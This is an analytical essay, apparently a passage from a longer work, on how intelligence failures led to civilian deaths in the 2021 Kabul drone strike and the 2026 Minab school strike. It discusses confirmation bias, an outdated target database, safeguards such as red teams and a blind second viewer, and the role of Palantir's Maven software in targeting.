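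The point about time fits al-Jadida, where soldiers were under fire and the strike came less than half an hour after the request, but not the compound in Pakistan, which the CIA had watched for weeks. Khan also found that civilians frequently died in strikes the military planned well in advance. In those cases, staff could have waited for longer video or looked for another source. Urban attributed misread video to confirmation bias, which he called "a real concern", but that is a separate problem in which the people are in plain view. His example was a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021.

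## Kabul 2021: live video read in the light of earlier intelligence

Unlike the strikes in Pakistan and Mosul, the Kabul strike killed some people who were outdoors and on camera. On 29 August 2021, the day before the last American troops left Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the courtyard of a family home. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer for the California-based aid group Nutrition and Education International (NEI), and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Drones had followed his car for about eight hours.

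### The wrong white Corolla

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan affiliate, had killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, described what followed in a September briefing, published by U.S. Central Command (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, most of them based on intercepted signals. Some of the reports conflicted, but a white Corolla came up repeatedly. Other intelligence pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners were using, and on the morning of 29 August the military sent as many as six Reaper drones to watch it.

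McKenzie gave this timeline:

| Local time | What the drones recorded |
|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | A white Corolla stops at the suspected compound. Two men get out, and a third gives them a bag. |
| 9:05 a.m. | The car picks up another man, who is carrying a bag. |
| 9:35 a.m. | The three men enter a compound that the military later learned contained an NEI office. |
| 11:19 a.m. | They unload bags and jugs from the boot, then drive away. |
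| 12:11 p.m. | The car stops at an office building, where it stays until 1:27. |
| 2:00 p.m. | The car returns to the NEI compound, where several men load the boot. |
| 3:47 p.m. | The car leaves with four men inside. |
| 4:11 to 4:39 p.m. | Three passengers get out, one at a time. |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backs into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. |
| 4:53 p.m. | The missile hits the car. |

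The military chose this Corolla because its model and a place it had stopped matched earlier intelligence. The model was weak evidence. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan and that threat reports from Kabul often mention them.

McKenzie maintained that ISIS-K used the compound and said that militants launched rockets from there the next day, but the New York Times found that the building was the home of Ahmadi's boss, who had asked him to collect a laptop. Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, adds that the military's own investigation placed the rocket attack about 200 metres from the supposed compound. Times journalists identified the car used to launch the rockets as a white Toyota, so the original intelligence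 may have been largely right, but about a car other than Ahmadi's. The military never tracked the Corolla that the intelligence described, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

### An aid worker's errands

Khan obtained 66 partly redacted pages of the military investigation through a lawsuit. They show how analysts interpreted the rest of Ahmadi's day once they suspected him.

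The airport bomber had carried his explosives in a black backpack, so the black laptop bag looked like a bomb. The "careful handling and size" of a package in the boot led analysts to judge that it contained explosives. In the afternoon, Ahmadi and a colleague loaded canisters that probably held water, which Ahmadi was taking home because the supply there was unreliable. He spent much of the day driving colleagues to and from work, which analysts called an "erratic route" of the kind ISIS-K recommended for avoiding security cameras.

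At about the time the men unloaded the jugs, the military received a report that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. The report seemed to match the video, but with dozens of reports coming in and a car that kept stopping, such a coincidence was quite likely. The public record connects the report to Ahmadi only through the analysts' assumption that he was the man it described.

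McKenzie said that over such a day "you begin to build probabilities", and he attributed the decision to the cumulative force of the intelligence, the car's position and the perceived threat. Invented figures show how this can go wrong. Suppose the analysts start with a 5% chance that the car is the attacker's. If they then see five suspicious acts and treat each as twice as likely from an attacker as from anyone else, their estimate rises to 63%. But if ordinary commuters carry bags, load water and drop off colleagues just as often as attackers do, the estimate should have stayed at 5%.

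The video was new and accurate, but the analysts relied on the earlier intelligence to interpret it, so an error in the intelligence became an error in their reading of the video. The video was therefore not independent evidence. Another eight hours of it might have made them more confident without making them more accurate, since Ahmadi would have kept doing ordinary things that they found suspicious.

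Ahmadi's two visits to the office of NEI, an American aid organisation, should have made the strike team doubt their theory, but they apparently didn't know what the building was. Steven Kwon, NEI's president, said he could not understand how the military had followed Ahmadi for eight hours without working out who he was or why he was there. Just Security notes that in 2015 an American aircrew in Afghanistan attacked a hospital run by an aid group, killing more than 40 people, after the Air Force failed to ensure that the crew had and used a no-strike list. The team in Kabul might have learned more from looking up the NEI office's address in an accurate register than from all the video.

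### Two minutes at the house

The drones watched the car for eight hours but the courtyard for only a few minutes. By McKenzie's timeline, the missile hit two minutes after Ahmadi arrived. US officials said the drone operator quickly scanned the area and judged with "reasonable certainty" that the strike would harm no women, children or other non-combatants, according to The Times of Israel's *US drone strike mistakenly targeted Afghan aid worker carrying water*.

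The strike team reported two adult men, one in the car and one beside it. The team took the man beside the car for a co-conspirator, but he was Ahmadi's cousin Naser, a former contractor for the US military. One official told investigators he believed the house was a staging point for the attack, largely because someone had shut the gate behind the car and someone was running in the courtyard. Relatives say children rushed out to greet Ahmadi and one got into the car, so the running figure may have been a child.

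The team tried to limit the harm. It waited until the car was stationary, set the missile to explode inside it, and expected the courtyard walls to shield pedestrians in the street. These steps could protect people in the street, but the people in most danger were in the courtyard.

In January 2022, under pressure from another lawsuit, the military released about 25 minutes of silent footage from two drones. *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the footage as blurry and hard to interpret. The camera with the better view into the courtyard recorded grainy black-and-white images, apparently thermal. The other camera's footage was sharper and mostly in colour, but its angle revealed little about who was in the courtyard. Both cameras filmed from above, which made people's heights hard to judge.

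Even so, about two and a half minutes before the explosion, one video briefly shows what seems to be a short figure in white next to a taller one in black. More figures move around over the next few minutes, and someone opens the front passenger door just before the blast. The other drone's picture shakes about 21 seconds before the explosion, which suggests that that drone fired the missile then. If so, the short figure appeared a little over two minutes before launch.

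Relatives said that some of the children were fatally wounded in rooms beside the courtyard. If those children stayed indoors, drone video could not have shown them, just as it could not have shown the families in the Mosul house.

### The inspector general's review

The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a second review by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who had no direct connection to operations in Afghanistan. Said presented his findings on 3 November 2021. His team had examined the same data as the strike team, as well as the strike team's communications, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. He blamed execution errors combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new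 information as support for what one already believes.

Said confirmed that the video showed a child two minutes before launch. He said the strike team "100% did not pick up on the child", but in remarks published by the NZ Herald he also said the child's presence was "100 per cent not obvious; you have to be looking for it". According to Just Security, he later told The New York Times that the video showed two children and four adults nine seconds before launch, though he thought the children would still have been easy to miss.

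Said recommended that the military adopt procedures to reduce confirmation bias, share information better during an operation, and review how it checks for civilians before a strike (Vergun, *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in Kabul*). To reduce confirmation bias, he proposed placing a "red team" alongside the strike team to challenge its interpretations. He said a red team member might point out that the activity on the screen "could be nefarious" but could also be "very benign" (Associated Press, *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, 2021).

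This was a sensible response to the misreading of the bag and the water. It would work best if the challengers could also look things up. A challenger who had only the video could have said that the canisters might hold water, but could not have known that NEI worked in the building where the men loaded them.

The legal finding is harder to assess because the full report is classified. A separate evaluation that the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General completed in 2022 is also classified. Human Rights Watch (2021) disagreed with Said, arguing that the known facts were compelling evidence that the strike team had not taken all feasible precautions. It also criticised the Pentagon's decision to hold nobody accountable.

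Much of this disagreement is about how much time the strike team had. Said stressed that he had weeks to study the data and the team had hours. McKenzie called it "not a rushed strike", yet in the same briefing he referred to "extreme time pressure". The pages Khan obtained weaken the argument that the team had to act quickly. One person interviewed for the military investigation said that, by the time the car reached the house, new intelligence indicated that ISIS-K had postponed the airport attack until the following day. The team went ahead partly because it feared losing the car. If that account is right, the team could probably have watched the courtyard for a few more minutes.

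Just Security criticises Said for limiting his advice to urgent self-defence strikes, since misread video and missed civilians were familiar problems in other kinds of strike. It also asks why, after two decades of drone strikes that had killed children, the team had no trained person whose job was to look for children.

### A viewer who does not know the target

Said's remark that you had to be looking for the child suggests another safeguard. A second viewer could watch the live video without knowing anything about the suspected target and report only who was present. This viewer would have no reason to see the man beside the car as a suspect, and might well recognize a small figure in white as a child. A red team, by contrast, knows the intelligence and challenges how it has been interpreted. Said's published recommendations do not include such a viewer, though his call to review the checks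 for civilians would allow for one.

Nobody has published a test of the idea on the Kabul footage. The best evidence that it might have worked is that two reviews under Said each found the child. But his reviewers could replay the video, and they knew that seven children had died, which primed them to see a child just as the strike team had been primed to see a bomber. A fairer test would mix the clip with clips of courtyards without children and show each one once, at normal speed, to people who did not know what had happened. It would also need to count false alarms, because commanders would soon ignore a viewer who often reported children who weren't there.

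The hours after the strike provide some further support. Within 20 minutes, members of the strike team learned that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties on the video. Within three hours, analysts reviewing it frame by frame had concluded that the strike had killed three children. They found the children once they were looking for casualties, but they took far longer than the two minutes available before launch, and they may have relied partly on footage of the aftermath.

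The CIA came closest to being a second viewer, because it was following the car with its own drone. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, cite three sources who said the agency warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children in the car. The warning came after the launch, seconds before impact. The Times later confirmed that the CIA drone had observed children, so they could be spotted live, at least from that drone's position. But the CIA analysts may have known about the suspected target, and they may have had a better view than the strike team.

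The CIA analysts' warning also came too late. They were not sitting with the strike team, and Lillis and colleagues could not establish whether the military had told the agency it was about to fire. A second viewer would need a direct line to the commander and would have to speak up before launch. In Kabul, that viewer would have had about two minutes to do so after the short figure first appeared.

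A timely warning would probably have caused at least a pause. According to the NZ Herald article, officials who knew a child was in the strike zone would most likely have considered whether they needed a more thorough assessment. McKenzie said the team was convinced the area was clear of civilians, and a report of even one child would have contradicted that. A child in a walled courtyard late in the afternoon would also have suggested a family home, with more people indoors. But the team believed the car could reach the airport within moments, and a commander who was sure it carried a bomb might have fired anyway. A defence official familiar with Said's review told the Associated Press that better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike.

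The second viewer might have saved the children but not Ahmadi. A report that a man, his cousin and a child were in the courtyard would not have ruled out that Ahmadi was carrying explosives, and the drone crews might have waited to strike until he drove off alone.

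## Minab 2026: a school struck from an old database entry

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. At least two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and killed about 156 people, most of them pupils. The intended target was a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, on the same block. Since at least 2018, satellite images had clearly shown that the building was a school.

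The staff who prepared the strike relied on a stored record of the building, not on a phone. Such a record shows what an analyst believed when writing it. An officer who reopens it before a strike is reusing a signal, just like one who checks the same phone twice.

### From naval base to school

The school building was originally part of the base. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that a fence was built between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2022, more walls separated a medical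 clinic from the surrounding buildings.

Anyone could also have found the school online. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes dozens of photographs of the pupils and their activities. The school appeared in a local business listing too. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites a satellite image from 1 December 2025, a Monday, that shows people outside the building.

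The school had ties to the IRGC. It was one of more than 30 with the same name that served families close to the IRGC or other state institutions, according to AP (2026), and some pupils were children of officers at the base, though others were local Baluch children. AP places the school inside the same walled compound as the base, and in May the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the site was an active IRGC base. This may explain how an analyst could mistake the whole block for military property. But officers' children are civilians, and experts told the Post that being next to a base, or even inside one, does not make a school a lawful target.

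### What the target database held

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military, had labeled the school building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite pictures. In March, investigators did not yet know why the data had not been updated.

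Nobody has published when an analyst last reviewed the entry. Its military label matched the site as it was before the fence went up, so the label was probably based on information at least ten years old. Someone may have renewed the entry since then without comparing it with a new image, in which case a recent review date would have made the label look current when it wasn't.

Database entries become less reliable with age, even if they were correct at first. If one building in 50 changed its use each year, about 18% of entries would be wrong after ten years. The true rate for buildings on a target list is unknown, and it is probably lower for missile silos than for offices on the edge of a naval base.

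The US government already had the correct information. A US official told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but the discovery did not reach enough other staffs and agencies. Bloomberg later reported that an analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. This account comes from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's September investigation. An officer who carefully reread the main database entry would still not have learned of the analyst's finding.

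Many officers share responsibility for verifying a target, but this protects civilians only if they consult different sources. If five officers each work from separate evidence and have a 50% chance of catching a wrong label, all five will miss it only about 3% of the time. If they all check only the same wrong entry, all five will approve the target and the error will never be caught.

The Times compares Minab with the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly concluded that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

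The military also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, which can in principle catch errors in the target database. But Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that staff knew the list was out of date and that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped the office's work on updating it. Nobody has established publicly whether the Minab school was on the list. If it wasn't, checking the list would have seemed to confirm the outdated database entry.

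### What the inquiries found, from March to October

President Trump first blamed Iran. Video released by an Iranian news agency then showed a Tomahawk hitting the base beside the school, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times reported the preliminary finding that US forces were responsible and had used outdated data. The officials it quoted stressed that important questions remained unanswered, above all why nobody had double-checked the information.

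Bryant had called in thousands of airstrikes before advising the Pentagon on targeting. He told The Intercept (2026) that operations commonly relied on outdated imagery, but that the first imagery and data on a target were "just the start". He called the strike a failure of basic targeting doctrine.

On 7 March, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for the attack to be investigated as a war crime. Eleven days later, Amnesty International (2026) concluded that the United States had violated international humanitarian law by failing to take all feasible precautions. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis for Just Security (Orenstein, 2026), emphasised learning from the strike and reforming the system to prevent a similar failure.

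Amnesty reached its conclusion before there were any public reports of warnings inside the military's own systems. In July, three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed repeated warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources said commanders had ignored the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the school strike.

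If the sources are right, the case for a breach is considerably stronger, because the software had already marked which entries staff needed to check. But the published accounts do not include the number of entries with warnings. If most entries on the target list had them, the alerts would have done little to single out the school, and commanders could have heeded them only by delaying much of the opening attack or assigning many more analysts.

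Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, a second CNN report in July, that within a week of the strike analysts had finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Commanders did not order the usual third stage, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace it. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and the official attributed the later delay to a need to examine failures that went back years. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers. Other commanders, who were still striking Iran at that time, could have used the findings to look for similar errors in their own target files.

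Bloomberg published the fullest account of the inquiry on 19 September. As Erfan relays it, officials involved in the review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on artificial intelligence. The Pentagon had cut about 90% of the staff who worked on reducing civilian harm, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

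The same month, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The mission considered the school clearly identifiable and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department did not consider the mission's report credible. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold its own report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the plan.

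The public account of the inquiry comes from anonymous officials. They agree that the data was outdated, and public satellite images support this. The reasons nobody corrected it are less certain, because officials from different agencies have an interest in who is blamed.

### What a recent image would have changed

Of the three things a re-check may establish, the most important in Minab was whether the building was still used for the purpose recorded in its file. A satellite image could have shown this, even if it was several years old. Erfan reports that a commercial image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

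The analyst would still have had to interpret the image correctly. A barracks can have a football pitch too, and someone who expects a barracks may mistake lines painted for school assembly for a parade ground. As in Kabul, earlier intelligence can shape what people see. In the Minab case, an analyst could have guarded against this by searching for the building's address or name, which would have led to photographs of small children in classrooms.

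The military's best defence is that it had too many targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, a repost of an Independent article, says the military reportedly added hundreds of new locations to its potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. The Times notes that staff sometimes do not verify information in the opening days of a war.

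But the workload does not look impossible. If comparing each entry with a recent image took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or two and a half eight-hour shifts for each of 25 analysts. Difficult sites would take longer, and there were presumably many more candidate targets than those struck on the first day. Still, the DIA and the geospatial agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's combatant commands, and officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years. Because buildings stay in place, staff could have done most of this work long before the war.

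Identifying the building as a school would have been enough to take it off the target list, without checking whether children were inside. A school is a civilian object even when it is empty, unless an enemy is using it for military purposes.

### Who was inside that morning

The pupils would still have been at risk if the military had recorded the school correctly. Amnesty found that the strikes also hit 12 structures in the IRGC compound next door. To attack those lawfully, planners would have had to consider how blast and fragments would affect anyone in the school. An old image of a playground cannot show how many people are at the school on a particular morning.

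A planner who knew only that the building was a school could have used the day and time to make a good first estimate of how many people were inside. The attack took place on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran, and Human Rights Watch asked whether those responsible should have known that the building would be full before midday. Iran's education ministry said the school had 264 pupils, according to an NBC report quoted by Airwars (2026). The planner could have expected a few hundred people on a Saturday morning and very few at midnight.

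On 28 February, however, the number of people in the school was changing by the minute. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Staff in Minab started calling parents, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Nasim Neyestani, a second-grade teacher, phoned parents, and 14 of her 22 pupils went home. She took the other eight to the prayer room, which the administration thought would be safer, but a missile hit it and killed them all.

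Accounts of the time of the strike vary. The provincial governor put it at 10:45, but a teacher who was in the yard with her class remembered the first missile at about 11:16. One mother said the school phoned at 11:08 and the missile struck as her husband arrived at 11:20. The later times fit better with the first social media reports, which appeared shortly after 11:30.

Fresh visual observation would probably have been unusually informative during that hour, because the sky was clear, children were in the yard, and parents were arriving to collect them. Full-motion video might have shown this, though flying a drone over a defended naval base on the first day of a war could have been impossible. Satellite images offered less information. Amnesty cites one taken at 10:23 that morning, roughly an hour before the missiles hit if the later times are right. It could show the building and perhaps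 people outdoors, but not the pupils in their classrooms or the parents who had yet to arrive.

The missile's flight time also limited how recent any check for civilians could be at impact. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, so one launched from 500 kilometres away would take about 34 minutes to reach its target. In that time a class can go home or parents can arrive at the gate. Operators can redirect newer versions in flight, so a late warning could save people, but only if someone were still watching the site.

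The death toll was uncertain for weeks. In March, Iranian officials reported figures of 168 and at least 175. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor revised the toll to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from the clinic's pharmacy and a six-month-old fetus. Middle East Eye's *Iran revises Minab school bombing death toll to 155* (2026) gives 155 because the breakdown it reports leaves out the fetus. The early figures may have counted some people twice, since doctors could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies and had to use DNA for many of them.

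Airwars now puts the death toll at 157 to 168 and has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Its lower figure is close to the prosecutor's, and it corroborated the official names with its own sources. A toll in the high 150s is therefore much better supported than 175, which Iranian officials gave before the identifications were complete.

### Maven's part in the strike

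The Maven Smart System is decision-support software made by the US company Palantir. It combines information from drones, satellites, radar and written reports on one display. Staff use it to find possible targets and assemble the material needed to approve them. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that also trained computer vision software to detect objects and people in drone footage. Unlike Lavender, which scored people from surveillance records, Maven handles many kinds of military information, including records of fixed sites.

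US forces used Maven to help identify targets for the Iran campaign. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, Maven helped staff cut the time they spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

This seems to conflict with CNN's account that the target-development platform contained warnings. Both can be true if the warnings concerned the age of the records and staff relied on Maven to find contradictions in them. They may also have been in different programs. A warning that an entry is ten years old gives an officer reason to look for newer information, but it does not show that the barracks has become a school. An officer who believes Maven would have caught such a change has less reason to act on the warning.

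Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human failing. The newspaper also reported that Claude, Anthropic's large language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The September finding of overreliance is compatible with this account, because people entered the wrong label years earlier and the later mistake was relying on the software to detect it. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, omits most of the causes listed in his article.

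It is not publicly known whether Maven proposed the school building as a target, ranked it, or only displayed an entry supplied by the DIA. No one has disclosed whether the software had access to the 2019 finding or to recent images of the site. If it had neither, it could only have compared the old entry with other records, which might contain the same mistake.

Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it nevertheless added a function to Maven that reviews the underlying intelligence again and flags inconsistencies people have missed. This function could catch an error like the one in Minab if it connects separate databases or compares each entry with a new image, but rereading only the main database would repeat the old check faster.

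### Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of such software often argue that better analysis will spare civilians. There is little public evidence to test this claim because the US military keeps secret how many of its strikes used Maven's algorithms. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation with The Intercept published in November, examines Somalia, where US special forces began using the software in December 2017. The United States had by then been fighting the militant group al-Shabaab and other insurgents there for more than a decade, so the periods before and after Maven's introduction can be compared. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with Maven's introduction and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

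The timing comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

An increase after December 2017 does not show that Maven caused it. In March of that year, President Trump had declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. This lifted the White House's stricter 2013 rules for strikes there, and American strikes became more frequent. If strikes and civilian deaths both double, the average number of civilians killed per strike stays the same. Even a rise in deaths per strike could come from looser rules, different targets or better reporting from the places hit. Harm might also have risen further without the software, so it may have helped even if no improvement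 is visible.

A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. The military could do this with its own records. The study would need to allow for the fact that commanders might have used Maven for the most difficult cases, but it would still be much more informative than comparing two periods. Shabibi's finding is a good reason to doubt unsupported claims that Maven made strikes safer, but it is only weak evidence that Maven made them deadlier.

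### When software reads the video

One strike shows more directly what the software can do. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, in 2019, most surveillance focused on the compound. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that the attack killed two agricultural labourers driving home from work at an olive press. Their friend Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

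The software correctly detected a vehicle. It was more likely to detect one than the people watching were, but detecting a vehicle is not evidence of who is in it. Better detection can put more civilians in danger if commanders treat whatever the software finds near a raid as a threat.

The same technology could improve a check for civilians. It can monitor a house for days and count the people entering and leaving, which analysts rarely have time to do. It might also have given the strike team in Kabul the second review of the footage it lacked, if it had recognised the small figure in the courtyard as a child.

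Much depends on whether analysts keep looking for themselves. Suppose an analyst and the software each detect a person in a courtyard 70% of the time. If they miss people for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same person only 9% of the time. But if the analyst looks only at what the software has highlighted, the person will go undetected at least 30% of the time, which is no better than using the software alone.

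The analyst and the software may also err for the same reason even when the analyst watches the full image, because a roof hides a sleeping family from both. If one system uses an old record to propose a building, finds movement there and labels the people as fighters because the building is listed as military, the video is no longer independent evidence about the building. Commanders would need to know what information the software used to interpret the images, as well as how often it was right.

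They would also need to know whether the software could have detected people at all. A count of zero over the school in Minab during lessons might have been accurate for an empty yard while the classrooms were full.
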